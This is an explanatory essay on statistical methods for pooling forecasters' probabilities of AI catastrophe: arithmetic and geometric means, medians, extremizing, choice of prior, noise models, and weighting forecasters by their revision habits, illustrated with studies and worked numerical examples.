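*Average probabilities, not log odds* also argues that the pooled probabilities of mutually exclusive events should add up to the pooled probability that any of them happens, and with geometric means they don't. To adapt its example, suppose two forecasters both put AI catastrophe at 10%. One thinks there is a 9% chance that people cause it by misusing AI and a 1% chance that AI causes it after escaping human control. The other thinks the reverse. Pooling each cause by the geometric mean of odds gives 3.1% twice, or 6.1% in total, although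 both forecasters said 10%.

A defender can rescale the pooled probabilities of the two causes and of no catastrophe so that they sum to 100%. The two causes then total 6.4%, which is still not 10%, so the aggregate would depend on whether the survey had asked about catastrophe as a whole or cause by cause.

The philosopher Toby Ord makes a practical case for the arithmetic mean. Suppose you can choose between a certain payoff of 10 and a gamble that pays 500 if it succeeds, and two experts put the chance of success at 10% and 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 using the arithmetic mean of 5.05%, but only about 5 using the geometric mean of about 1%. If the first expert may well be right, the gamble is the better choice, no matter how much lower the second expert's estimate is.

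Ord also gives an example that points the other way. If two forecasts put an institution's annual chance of failure at 10% and 0.1%, they imply expected lifetimes of 10 and 1,000 years, which average 505 years. An institution with that expected lifetime has an annual failure rate of 0.2%, well below both averages. Ord therefore prefers to work out the quantity that matters under each forecast and then average the results.

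### If everyone is describing the same world

The case for the geometric mean is strongest when forecasters have much the same evidence and differ because of error. Suppose the evidence justifies 1%, but half of a panel overstates the odds tenfold and answers 9.2%, while the other half understates them tenfold and answers 0.1%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to exactly 1%, while the arithmetic mean of their probabilities is 4.6%. If the errors were only threefold, the arithmetic mean would be 1.6%. Larger errors therefore raise the arithmetic mean and make the panel seem more worried, even if nobody has learned anything.

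The case for the geometric mean depends on errors being proportional. If the evidence justifies 2% and people are off by 1.9 points in either direction, they will answer 0.1% and 3.9%, and the geometric mean will be too low at 0.6%. Proportional errors are more plausible for small probabilities, because someone who should say 1% could easily say 10%, which is nine points too high, but can't be nine points too low.

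The geometric mean also deals neatly with news that everyone sees and interprets alike. Suppose a test result triples each panelist's odds of catastrophe. Their forecasts become 0.3%, 2.9%, 5.8%, 25% and 75%, with a geometric mean of 8.2%. Tripling the odds of the old geometric mean gives 8.2% as well. The arithmetic mean fails this test, since the new forecasts average 21.8% but tripling the odds of the old average gives 30.2%. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) credits this objection to Dalkey, who raised it in 1975. (With an odd number of forecasters the median passes, since tripling everyone's odds doesn't change who is in the middle.)

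Defenders of the arithmetic mean reply that the evidence should also change how much we trust each forecaster. Suppose the test result had a 90% chance of appearing if a catastrophe is coming and a 30% chance if not. The forecaster at 50% would then have given the result a 60% chance of appearing, and the one at 0.1% about 30%. Once it appears, the weight of the forecaster who was at 50% should rise from 20% to 32%. With everyone's weight adjusted, the new forecasts average 30.2%, the same figure as updating the original average directly.

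A survey that weights everyone equally in every round leaves out this adjustment, so its arithmetic mean will move too little if one panelist has the right theory and the others don't.

The choice also depends on which mistakes we care about. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, prove that each average is the best choice under a different scoring rule, in that it guarantees the largest average improvement over picking one of the forecasts at random. Suppose the forecasts are 1% and 50%. Under the Brier score, reporting their arithmetic mean of 25.5% improves on a random pick by 0.06 on average, whether or not the event happens. Under the logarithmic score, reporting the geometric mean of their odds, equivalent to a probability of 9.1%, improves on it by 0.26 either way.

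The result favours the geometric mean for anyone who, like Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, prefers the logarithmic score for rare events. But the geometric mean is only guaranteed to improve on picking a forecaster at random, and both forecasters could be badly wrong.

Neither average adds up evidence that different people hold privately. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) interprets the geometric mean as an average of the experts' evidence. Suppose two experts start at 50%, find independent evidence, and both move down to 25%. Their combined evidence justifies 10%. If they had started at 10% and moved up to 25%, their combined evidence would justify 50%. Any average of two 25% forecasts is 25%, which is why some forecasters extremize the average.

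### Outliers

The argument for a median or a trimmed mean is that some answers are bad. One reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagines asking ten people for the chance of winning a lottery with random numbers. Nine say 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10. The median is 1 in 100 million, but the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket an excellent investment.

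Another reader answers with a case in which the outlier is right. Ten people estimate the chance that within a year you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine calculate from the length of the sequence that the chance is tiny. The tenth looks the sequence up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid, and says 1 in 10. The numbers could be the same as in the lottery case, so no formula that uses only the numbers can give the right answer in both cases.

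The person who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 50% might be careless, or might have seen something inside a laboratory that the others haven't. The median is the same in both cases. Trimming has the same problem, though it matters less if we then take a geometric mean. Dropping the highest and lowest of our five forecasts cuts the arithmetic mean from 12.6% to 4.3%, but the geometric mean only from 2.9% to 2.8%.

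### What do past forecasts show?

In an essay, Jaime Sevilla recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default, mainly because of its track record. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) used forecasts from more than 1,300 experts on 69 geopolitical questions. By Sevilla's account, the geometric mean did better on those questions than both the arithmetic mean and the median.

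Sevilla also objects that the arithmetic mean wastes information. If an outsider says 10% and a well-informed insider says 0.1%, the mean is about 5%. If the insider says 0.01% instead, the mean is still about 5%, while the geometric mean falls from 1.04% to 0.33%. But the example assumes that the person who knows more gives the lower forecast. When the usual expectation is far below 50%, someone who says 50% is also claiming to know a great deal.

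A reader of the essay compared the methods on 847 resolved Metaculus questions. Lower scores are better in every column.

| | Brier, equal weights | Brier, recent forecasts weighted more | Log score, equal weights | Log score, recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.370 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 | 0.417 | 0.380 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.438 | 0.392 |

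The geometric mean came out ahead each time, but giving more weight to recent forecasts improved every method by more than switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean did.

Sevilla later narrowed the recommendation, keeping the geometric mean as the default for people's considered overall judgments but advising the arithmetic mean for models with mutually exclusive assumptions. For panels with badly calibrated outliers, Sevilla now advised excluding those forecasters, or using the median if that isn't possible. Sevilla had also suggested a geometric mean of the raw probabilities, which leans towards zero, because Metaculus users tended to overestimate the chance that something interesting would happen. That method had beaten the geometric mean of odds in the first comparison, but it didn't when Sevilla repeated the test, and Sevilla withdrew the suggestion.

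The geometric mean may have scored better partly for reasons that don't apply to AI catastrophe. It tends to give more extreme probabilities than the arithmetic mean, so it will score better whenever a crowd is underconfident, as Metaculus users were at the time. When Sevilla adjusted each average by the amount that would have given it the best score, their Brier scores were identical and the geometric mean did better only on the logarithmic score. The geometric mean also gives lower probabilities to unlikely events, which improves its score if the crowd overestimates them.

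Few of these questions had probabilities near 1%, where the choice matters most. Sevilla estimates that when individual forecasts lie between 10% and 90%, the two means usually differ by at most 3 percentage points. The forecasts in the Metaculus comparison were also whole percentages from 1% to 99%, so none was as low as the 0.1% in our panel.

More questions would help, but slowly. Suppose one rule gives a probability of 1% and another gives 2% for each of 100 independent questions. The chance that none of the events will happen is 37% if the first rule is right and 13% if the second is. Even that outcome would therefore favour the first rule by less than three to one.

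The two averages are easier to test against each other when forecasters disagree widely. Across 100 questions on which forecasters were as divided as our panel, we would expect about 13 of the events to happen if the arithmetic mean were right and about 3 if the geometric mean were. But forecasters rarely disagree that much about tournament questions such as next year's elections, and when they do, it's probably not because they have different theories, as they may about advanced AI. Tournaments can therefore show which average is most accurate when disagreement comes from ordinary errors and differences in information, but not whether disagreement about AI catastrophe is of that kind.

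### "Dissolving" AI risk

The choice of average determined the headline number in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay by Alex Bates, one of the winners of Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. Respondents estimated the probability of each of six steps, taken from Carlsmith's earlier work, that lead from the invention of human-level AI to an existential catastrophe caused by AI that nobody controls. They gave each probability on the assumption that the previous steps had happened.

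Bates then built 5,000 synthetic forecasts. Each was the product of six answers, one per step, each from a randomly chosen respondent. The geometric mean of odds of these forecasts was 1.6%, which became the headline figure. Their simple mean was about 9.6%.

The two results differ so much because a low answer at any step makes the whole product low, and a high answer at another step can't offset it. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves that unchanged. Many synthetic forecasts were therefore very low, and the geometric mean is sensitive to low forecasts.

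Critics objected that Bates had described the synthetic forecasts as worlds we might live in, with a 7.6% chance that we live in one where the risk exceeds 35%. Probabilities across possible worlds must be averaged arithmetically, for the same reason as in the Cambridge example. Those dangerous worlds contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35 = 2.7% to the overall risk, so it can't be 1.6%. If the forecasts are possible worlds, as Bates described them, the overall risk is their arithmetic mean, 9.6%.

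Bates replied that the choice of average was secondary to the essay's main point, the shape of the distribution, in which about half of the synthetic forecasts were below 3%. The shape may well matter for policy, since a world with a 1% risk calls for different measures from one with a 50% risk. But a funder who wants a single probability still has to average over both.

The geometric mean would be easier to defend if the 5,000 forecasts were people's opinions about one world, but Bates created them by combining different people's answers. This method also treats the answers at different steps as independent, although someone who is optimistic about one step may be optimistic about the others. In an example from the discussion, Aida gives 10% at every step and Bjorn gives 99%. Their own totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If we mix their answers at random, the simple mean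 falls to 2.6%, because almost every mixture contains several of Aida's low answers.

The effect in the survey was smaller but still large:

| Forecasts averaged | Geometric mean of odds | Simple mean |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, with answers mixed between people | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Each person's own six answers multiplied | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Some respondents skipped questions, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable. Bates considered the difference tolerable for estimates uncertain by a factor of ten or more. But mixing the answers nearly halved the simple mean, and correcting that wouldn't settle which average to use.

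A bigger discrepancy comes from how the question is asked. When Bates asked the same people directly for the overall probability, the geometric mean of their answers was 23.2%, ten times the 2.3% calculated from their estimates for the six steps. Choosing a different average can't resolve this, because the same people gave inconsistent answers. Perhaps they found it hard to assume that all the earlier steps had happened, or perhaps their direct answers were too high.

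A different independence assumption appears in models where a catastrophe requires several safeguards to fail. *What are the odds?* (2025) points out that a model may count four layers of protection when there are effectively two, because some layers fail together. If each layer has a 20% chance of failing, four independent layers all fail 0.16% of the time, while two both fail 4% of the time. If everyone on a panel makes this mistake, the error will remain whichever average is used.

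### Zeros and rounding

A forecast of exactly zero has odds of zero, so a single one makes the geometric mean zero, even if every other forecast is high. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes this as a veto. If someone else answers 100%, the geometric mean is undefined. By contrast, replacing the 0.1% in our panel with zero leaves the arithmetic mean at 12.6% and the median at 2%. The median becomes zero only if about half the panel answers zero.

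The usual remedy is to replace zeros with a small positive number, but the result depends heavily on which one. If the lowest of our five forecasters says zero, replacing it with 1% gives a geometric mean of 4.5%, while 0.1% gives 2.9% and one in a million gives 0.7%. Bates changed zeros to 1% and answers of 100% to 99%, so a respondent who said 99.9% counted as more certain than one who said 100%.

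Rounding causes the same problem on a smaller scale. If the panel answers in whole percentages, the 0.1% becomes zero, and so does the geometric mean. If the survey form accepts nothing below 1%, the geometric mean rises to 4.5%. Rounding high estimates affects the arithmetic mean more. If someone who believes 47% says 50%, the arithmetic mean rises by 0.6 points and the geometric mean by less than 0.1 points. Asking for answers in the form "1 in X" would preserve small probabilities, but it may also change people's answers, as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's survey of the public suggests.

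## When does extremizing help, and what does it do to a small probability?

All the averages in the last section give a number between the panel's lowest and highest forecasts, but the right answer can lie outside that range. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give the example of a basket holding a fair coin and a coin with two heads. Someone takes out a coin at random, and two forecasters estimate the probability that it is the two-headed one. Both start at 50%. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so anyone who sees the coin land heads should move to odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. If both watched the same flip, the best combined forecast is also 67%. If they watched different flips and both saw heads, the combined odds are 4 to 1, or 80%.

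The forecasters say 67% either way, so no formula that uses only their forecasts can be right in both cases.

Extremizing multiplies the log-odds distance between an aggregate and a reference point by some factor. With separate flips the right factor is 2, which moves the aggregate from 67% to 80%. The log-odds of 67% are 0.69 above those of 50%, and doubling that distance gives 1.39, or 80%. With a shared flip the right factor is 1, which leaves the aggregate unchanged. A factor below 1 pulls the aggregate towards the reference point, which researchers call anti-extremizing.

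### Why an average can be too cautious

*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (Satopää, 2017) describes a patient who has an MRI scan and a blood test, both with reassuring results. One doctor sees only the scan, another sees only the blood test, and each puts the chance that the patient is healthy at 90%. Anyone who saw both results should be more than 90% sure, but any average of the two forecasts is exactly 90%. As in the private-signal example for inflation, averaging doesn't undo each person's caution.

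Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, explain the problem as double counting of the prior. Suppose a bank offers a new kind of loan and considers every default rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, so the prior for any one loan is 50%. Two experts each examine two different loans, and all four have defaulted. By Bayes' rule, each expert should give the next loan a 75% chance of default, whereas someone who had examined all four should say 83%. Averaging the experts' forecasts still gives 75%, because each forecast includes the prior and the average in effect counts it twice instead of once.

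Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, prove that if forecasters are calibrated and don't always agree, any weighted average of their forecasts is too close to the event's long-run frequency. Satopää extends the criticism to medians, trimmed means and geometric means. But both results assume that forecasters use their own evidence correctly. If they overreact to it, their average may already be far enough from the long-run frequency, or too far.

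### The partial information framework

In the framework that Satopää and colleagues built around the coin example, forecasters disagree only because they have different evidence. The framework assumes a large pool of small facts, some favouring the event and some counting against it. The event happens if the facts favour it on balance. Each forecaster sees part of the pool and reports the correct probability given that part.

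How much to extremize depends on how much of the pool of evidence each forecaster sees and how much of it any two forecasters have in common. If everyone sees the same part, the forecasts are identical and need no correction. If the parts don't overlap, the evidence adds up and the aggregate should be far more extreme than any average of the forecasts. Between these cases, the extremizing factor should rise with the number of forecasters, their expertise and the variety of their sources, and fall the more they work together.

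The model can estimate both quantities from the forecasts on a single question, without any past record. It treats forecasts far from 50% as a sign that the forecasters know a lot, and similar forecasts as a sign that they know the same things. Satopää and colleagues tested it on forecasts by 44 superforecasters of 123 geopolitical events, 23 of which happened. The arithmetic mean had a Brier score of 0.132, the average of the log-odds 0.128, and the model's aggregate 0.123. Always forecasting 19%, the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.152.

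The gain is small, and the method has a drawback for AI catastrophe because it fixes the prior at 50%. Under that prior, a panel that agrees on 1% would need a great deal of evidence against a catastrophe, but the panelists may say 1% simply because they started near 1% and have learned very little. The model also assumes that every panelist is calibrated, so it would treat an overconfident forecast as a well-informed one.

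### What factors have worked in the past?

In Satopää, Baron and colleagues' study of 69 geopolitical questions, the extremized geometric mean of odds scored better than the plain one. The best factor was between 1.16 and 3.92. That range may be tolerable for forecasts between 20% and 80%. But the geometric mean for the last section's five-person panel was 2.9%. Extremizing it away from 50%, as the study did, would give 1.7% with the lowest factor and about one in a million with the highest. The researchers also chose the factor after they knew the outcomes, which makes extremizing look better than it would have at the time.

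Forecasts from people who worked together needed less extremizing. According to Satopää and colleagues, the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or none, because the members are well informed and share what they find. Forecasts from people who rated their own expertise highly also seemed to need less.

On Metaculus, extremizing didn't reliably help. On the site's resolved questions, an extremized geometric mean of odds scored slightly worse than the plain one. A smaller factor of 1.5 did better in a later test, but some factor would have improved any set of past forecasts that wasn't perfectly calibrated. By Metaculus's own measure, the community was 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% afterwards, so a factor fitted to the older questions would have been too large for the newer ones. Over about 200 questions, refitting the factor each time to the latest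 100 questions gave almost the same results as the plain geometric mean.

### A rule for the size of the correction

The right factor can be worked out on the log-odds scale, where independent pieces of evidence add up. Suppose that everyone on a panel starts from the same prior, and that each person overreacts to their evidence by a fraction t. Then each person reports

log-odds = prior + (1 + t) × own evidence,

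and the panel's average is

average log-odds = prior + (1 + t) × average evidence.

Let n be the number of independent shares that the panel's evidence is worth. If three people have completely separate evidence, n is 3, and if they all have the same evidence, n is 1. The correct forecast is then

correct log-odds = prior + n × average evidence.

To get from the average to the correct forecast, we have to multiply the average's distance from the prior by n/(1 + t).

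Suppose a panel starts at 1% and sees evidence that on average justifies doubling the odds. Everyone overreacts by half, so they multiply the odds by 2^1.5, or 2.8, and the panel's average is 2.8%. If n is 3, the combined evidence justifies multiplying the odds by 2³ = 8, which gives 7.5%, so the right extremizing factor is 3/1.5 = 2. If n is only 1.2, the combined evidence justifies multiplying them by 2^1.2, or about 2.3. The right factor is then 1.2/1.5 = 0.8, and the aggregate should move back towards the prior, from 2.8% to 2.3%.

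The model of Satopää and colleagues shows how n depends on overlap. If there are N people, and any two of them have a fraction λ of their evidence in common, then

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)λ).

Their model has no overreaction, and its factor is close to n when each person holds only a small part of the relevant evidence. The table adds 50% overreaction.

| Evidence that any two people share | n, 5 people | Factor, 5 people | n, 25 people | Factor, 25 people |
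|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3.3 | 25 | 16.7 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 75% | 1.25 | 0.83 | 1.3 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.72 | 1.1 | 0.74 |
| All | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |

A larger panel adds little once people share much of their evidence. However many people join, n can't exceed 1/λ, so it stays below 2 if any two people share half of what they know. This is because when a large panel's average is far from the prior, the most likely cause is the evidence everyone shares, which we should count only once.

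If a panel's members overreact by 50% and share more than two thirds of their evidence, their combined forecast needs anti-extremizing, whatever the panel's size. Panels on AI catastrophe may well share that much, since most news about AI is public. But nobody has measured the overlap, and the 50% estimate comes from economic forecasts.

### The reference point can reverse the correction

Many studies extremize by moving the forecast away from 50%, towards whichever of 0 or 100% is nearer. This was right for the basket with two coins. If the basket instead holds 99 fair coins and the two-headed one, the prior is 1%. Each forecaster sees a separate flip land heads and forecasts 2%. Two heads multiply the odds by four, so the combined forecast should be 3.9%. Doubling the log-odds distance from 50% gives 0.04% instead, about a hundred times too low. Extremizing from 50% lowers the forecast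 even though both flips were evidence for the two-headed coin.

Satopää and Ungar make the same point about a region where it rains on 20% of days. If forecasts for tomorrow average 30%, the forecasters have seen signs of rain, and extremizing should raise the average. Pushing it towards zero, the nearer extreme, would make the forecast worse.

For the five-person panel with a pooled forecast of 2.9%, the choice of prior matters more than the choice of average did:

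| Prior | Factor 0.8 | Factor 1.5 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 34% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 14% | 47% |
| 1% | 2.3% | 4.8% | 8.0% |
| 5% | 3.2% | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 5.7% | 0.5% | 0.09% |

With a factor of 1.5, the same 2.9% becomes 0.5% if we measure from 50% and 14% if we measure from 0.1%. In the second case, the log-odds of 2.9% are about −3.52, which is 3.39 above the log-odds of 0.1% (−6.91). Multiplying this distance by 1.5 gives 5.09, and adding that to −6.91 gives −1.82, or 14%.

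A lower prior leads to a higher extremized forecast. If everyone started at 0.1% and they now average 2.9%, they must have seen alarming evidence. Extremizing assumes that different people saw different parts of that evidence, so it raises the forecast further. If they started at 10%, their evidence must have been reassuring, and extremizing lowers the forecast. With an extremizing factor of 2, dividing the prior odds by ten multiplies the odds of the extremized forecast by ten.

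*Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) considers many experts who share a prior and whose evidence is independent once we know whether the event will happen. Someone who knew the prior could combine their forecasts perfectly, but the paper proves that if the prior is unknown, no method does noticeably better in the worst case than ignoring the experts and saying 50%. For example, if a hundred experts all say 3%, the event is almost certain if their shared prior was 1% and almost impossible if it was 5%.

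### How much does a known prior help?

Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, study how well an aggregator who knows the prior, but not how the experts' evidence overlaps, is guaranteed to do. Their benchmark is the reduction in squared error, relative to the prior, that a forecaster with all of the evidence would achieve. They calculate what share of that reduction the aggregator can guarantee.

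With five experts, picking one at random guarantees 20% of the possible improvement. Taking the arithmetic mean guarantees about 34%, and no method that ignores the prior can guarantee more than 36%. Moving the mean away from the prior guarantees 41%. The formula is

aggregate = prior + d × (mean − prior),

and for N experts they recommend

d = N(√(3N² − 3N + 1) − 2) / (N² − N − 1).

This gives 1.29 for two experts, 1.53 for five and 1.69 for 25, and it never exceeds √3, about 1.73.

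The factor stays modest because an aggregator who can't tell which situation applies needs one that works reasonably well across very different situations. In one example, each expert knows a separate number and the quantity to forecast is the sum of all the numbers. With a prior of zero, the right factor is then N, the number of experts. If all the experts have the same number, the right factor is 1.

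#### Assumptions behind the result

The guarantee requires experts' evidence to be what Neyman and Roughgarden call projective substitutes, which roughly means that each expert's evidence becomes less useful as we learn what the others know. But evidence can also become more useful when combined. Suppose two experts each know one of two random digits, either 0 or 1, and the question is whether the digits match. Each expert can only say 50%, but together they know the answer. On AI risk, one person might know that a company's safeguards depend on a certain monitoring tool, while another knows that the tool doesn't work. Neither fact is very alarming alone, and no formula can recover what they imply together from the two forecasts.

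The result also assumes calibrated experts who share a prior. It says nothing about people who overreact.

Neyman and Roughgarden also use a different scale, extremizing the arithmetic mean in percentage points rather than log-odds. The five-person panel has a mean of 12.6%, and their factor of 1.53 gives 19.2% with a prior of 0.1% and 18.8% with a prior of 1%. The results are close because the two priors are less than one percentage point apart. With a prior of 50%, the formula gives about −7%, which isn't a probability. Their guarantee is also about squared error, which barely distinguishes small probabilities.

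*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* applies Neyman's factor to Metaculus questions. It reports good performance but acknowledges that the theory doesn't clearly apply there. Anyone who applied a factor of 1.5 or 1.7 to the log-odds from a panel on AI catastrophe would be borrowing it from a theorem about a different average, a different scale and better-behaved forecasters.

### What would be a defensible prior for AI catastrophe?

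The reference point has to be the panelists' own prior, before they considered the evidence, because the distance from someone else's prior doesn't measure how far the panel has moved. If panelists started with different priors, as forecasters of AI risk seem to have done, the right reference point is the average of their starting log-odds. This average is hard to find out, because people who have followed AI for years can't easily say what they would think without that evidence.

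Knowing nothing about a question doesn't make 50% a neutral prior. If we knew nothing about catastrophes caused by misuse, by accident or by an AI escaping control, we would have to give each of them 50%, but the probabilities of three mutually exclusive causes can't add up to 150%.

We could also get a prior by counting the years without an AI catastrophe, and it would be low. But nearly all of those years passed without any AI capable of causing one, so the count is weak evidence about a world with much more capable systems. The table shows how much the choice between 1% and 0.1% matters.

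Earlier published estimates could also serve as the prior. The background material for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included several estimates of exactly 5%, and extremizing away from 5% by a factor of 1.5 would lower the panel's 2.9% to 2.2%. However, those estimates already reflect many of the arguments that panelists rely on, so 5% is a reasonable prior only if the panelists started from it and then learned something else.

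The panel's own previous forecast is easier to defend, because at least the same people gave it. If the pooled forecast was 2% last year and is 2.9% now, a factor of 1.5 gives 3.5%. If it was 4% last year, the same factor gives 2.4%. These results are much closer together than those in the table, because we are extremizing only a year's change. The factor should then reflect how widely people shared the new evidence and how strongly they reacted to it. This approach takes last year's forecast as given, so any mistake in it remains.

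The martingale property provides a check on very low priors. A rational forecaster who starts at 0.1% has at most a one in 139 chance of ever reaching 13.9%, the unrounded figure behind the table's 14%. So anyone who extremizes to 14% from a prior of 0.1% is claiming that the panel collectively holds evidence so strong that it should turn up in fewer than 1% of such cases. That is possible, but it would often be more likely that the prior was too low or the forecasts were too high.

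### Noise and overconfidence

The partial information framework treats every difference between forecasters as a difference in evidence. The bias-information-noise (BIN) model, which Satopää and colleagues published in 2021, adds bias and noise as possible sources. In this model, all the signals about an event add up to a total, and the event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster forms an impression of this total. Bias is how far the impression is too high or too low on average. Information is how much the impression varies with the true total (their covariance), and noise is the rest of the impression's variance.

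To separate these components, the model assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. Someone who knew their impressions were noisy would already have made their forecasts less extreme. A noisy forecaster who doesn't know it will be overconfident, and extremizing that forecaster's answers would increase the overconfidence.

In another version of the paper's coin-toss example, the forecaster must again give the probability of two heads. They hear the results of two tosses and think both count, but the second is an unrelated toss. So they say 100% if they hear two heads and 0% otherwise. The variance of these forecasts is 0.1875, of which 0.0625 is information and 0.125 is noise.

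The event happens half the time when this forecaster says 100% and one time in six when they say 0%. The best correction is therefore to move each forecast two thirds of the way back towards the base rate of 25%, which turns 100% into 50% and 0% into 17%. The remaining third equals the share of the variance that is information (0.0625/0.1875).

Averaging can make this correction unnecessary. Suppose a thousand forecasters all hear the true first toss, but each hears a different unrelated second toss. If the first toss is heads, about half of them say 100% and half say 0%, so their arithmetic mean is close to 50%, the right answer. If it is tails, they all say 0%, which is also right. But if everyone hears the same unrelated toss, they all make the same mistake, and the average is as bad as any individual forecast. A frightening film that many panelists have just seen could affect a survey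 on AI risk in the same way.

We can adjust the earlier rule for noise. If a share r of the variance in the panel's average comes from evidence and the rest from noise, the best factor is roughly r × n/(1 + t). With n = 3 and t = 0.5, the factor is 2 without noise and 1.4 if 30% of the variance is noise.

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to a four-year geopolitical tournament, where training in probabilistic reasoning, working in teams and selecting the best performers had each improved accuracy. Noise reduction contributed most to all three improvements, even though the training was intended to reduce bias. This supports averaging, which reduces noise. It also suggests that much of the disagreement between untrained forecasters is noise rather than evidence, so that part of the disagreement gives no reason to extremize.

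When Satopää and colleagues later compared ways of combining forecasts, prediction markets and more complex statistical methods reduced bias as well as noise, and extracted more information. Researchers can therefore improve on the average in tournaments, where they can test an aggregate against outcomes.

### Methods that can move the aggregate either way

Lichtendahl and colleagues derive aggregates that extremize in some cases and anti-extremize in others. Even when experts have separate evidence, the arithmetic mean of their forecasts is sometimes too far from the prior. In one of the paper's models, two experts start at 19%, then one moves to 36% and the other to 10%. The mean is 23%, but the model's formula gives 21%, closer to the prior, because the fall to 10% is almost as strong evidence as the rise to 36%, although it is only about half as large in percentage points.

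In two pilot studies, on mortgage defaults and defective used cars, their method was more accurate than existing ones. The forecasts came from statistical and machine learning algorithms. The researchers learned how much to extremize from large sets of known outcomes, which nobody has for AI catastrophe.

*Regularized Aggregation of One-Off Probability Predictions* describes a method that doesn't need them. It measures how much the forecasters disagree about a single event and treats as noise any disagreement beyond what differing evidence would produce. On data from the four-year tournament, it had a better Brier score than simple averaging. This method is closer to what a panel on AI catastrophe needs, though the tournament's questions were about geopolitics and resolved quickly.

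The same idea gives a reason to distrust the 14% figure for the five-person panel. If everyone had started at 0.1%, a calibrated forecaster would reach 50% or more at most once in 500 cases, so at most about 1% of five-person panels should include such a forecaster. This panel includes someone at 50%. Most likely, either that person started well above 0.1%, so the reference point is wrong, or much of the 50% is noise, which an extremizing factor of 1.5 would amplify.

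## Should forecasters be weighted by how they revise?

Extremizing changes a panel's average but still weights every member equally. A panel's organisers could instead give more weight to members who revise the way good forecasters do. Revisions are visible straight away, so the organisers could identify these members before outcomes are known.

The main evidence that revisions reveal skill comes from *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020), which studied 515 volunteers in the same geopolitical tournament that Augenblick and Rabin used. The tournament had 481 questions, which stayed open for a median of 81 days. The volunteers worked alone, could change a forecast whenever they liked, and could see their own Brier scores.

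The researchers measured three habits. Update frequency is the number of forecasts a person makes per question, not counting repeats. Update size is the average change in percentage points, ignoring direction. Confirmation is the share of forecasts that re-enter the previous number. Someone who says 25%, enters 25% again, then moves to 45% and finally to 9% has an update frequency of three, an update size of 28 points and a confirmation share of one in four. The average volunteer made two forecasts per question and moved by 20 points at a time.

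Atanasov and colleagues randomly split each person's questions into two halves, measured the habits on one half, and used them to predict accuracy on the other. They did this for 50 random splits.

| Habit | Correlation of the habit between halves | Correlation with error in the other half | Effect on error, other habits held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update frequency | 0.98 | −0.32 | −0.079 |
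| Update size | 0.79 | 0.45 | +0.098 |
| Confirmation | 0.83 | 0.04 | +0.028 |

All three habits are even more stable than accuracy, which has a correlation of 0.75 between halves. The last column gives the change in a person's standardised Brier score when the habit rises by one standard deviation. On the ordinary Brier scale, which runs from 0 to 2, a typical untrained volunteer scored 0.36. The model predicts 0.33 for someone who moves by 10 points at a time and 0.39 for someone who moves by 31.

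Superforecasters moved by only 11 points on average and made 5.1 forecasts per question. Even among them, those who made smaller updates were more accurate. The effects of frequency and confirmation were in the same direction as before but no longer statistically significant.

Update size adds much less once an organiser knows how accurate people have been. With past accuracy in the model, its effect falls from 0.098 to 0.024, compared with 0.173 for past accuracy. (The article's running text prints the 0.024 with a minus sign, which is a mistake. Its table has a plus, and the effect was positive in 97% of the repeated tests.)

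### Why larger updates would still have helped

Slightly larger updates would have improved the volunteers' forecasts a little, although these results seem to imply that people should change their forecasts less. When the researchers recalculated everyone's forecasts with updates 20–30% larger, the Brier scores of the final forecasts improved by 0.3%. Smaller updates made them worse, by up to 4%. About 65% of the volunteers would have done better with larger updates and 25% with smaller ones.

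Both findings can be true because small updates came mainly from people whose first estimates were good. Suppose an event isn't going to happen. One person starts at 15% and falls to 10%, while another starts at 50% and falls to 15%. The second person's update is seven times as large and their final forecast is worse, but it would have been even worse if they had updated less. In the tournament, the effect of update size was 0.121 on the error of first forecasts and only 0.044 on the error of last forecasts. Update frequency had almost no relation to the error of first forecasts but a strong one (−0.181) to the error of last forecasts.

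In Scientific American's *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes*, Atanasov likens frequent updaters to Aesop's tortoise because they worked hard and improved over time. Small updaters were more like the hare, as they did well on reasoning tests and started near the right answer but weren't especially hardworking.

An experiment supports this reading. The tournament's organisers gave about half of the volunteers, chosen at random, an hour of forecasting training, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened and to average conflicting sources. The trained group became more accurate and made updates 12% smaller, although the organisers had not told them to make smaller updates.

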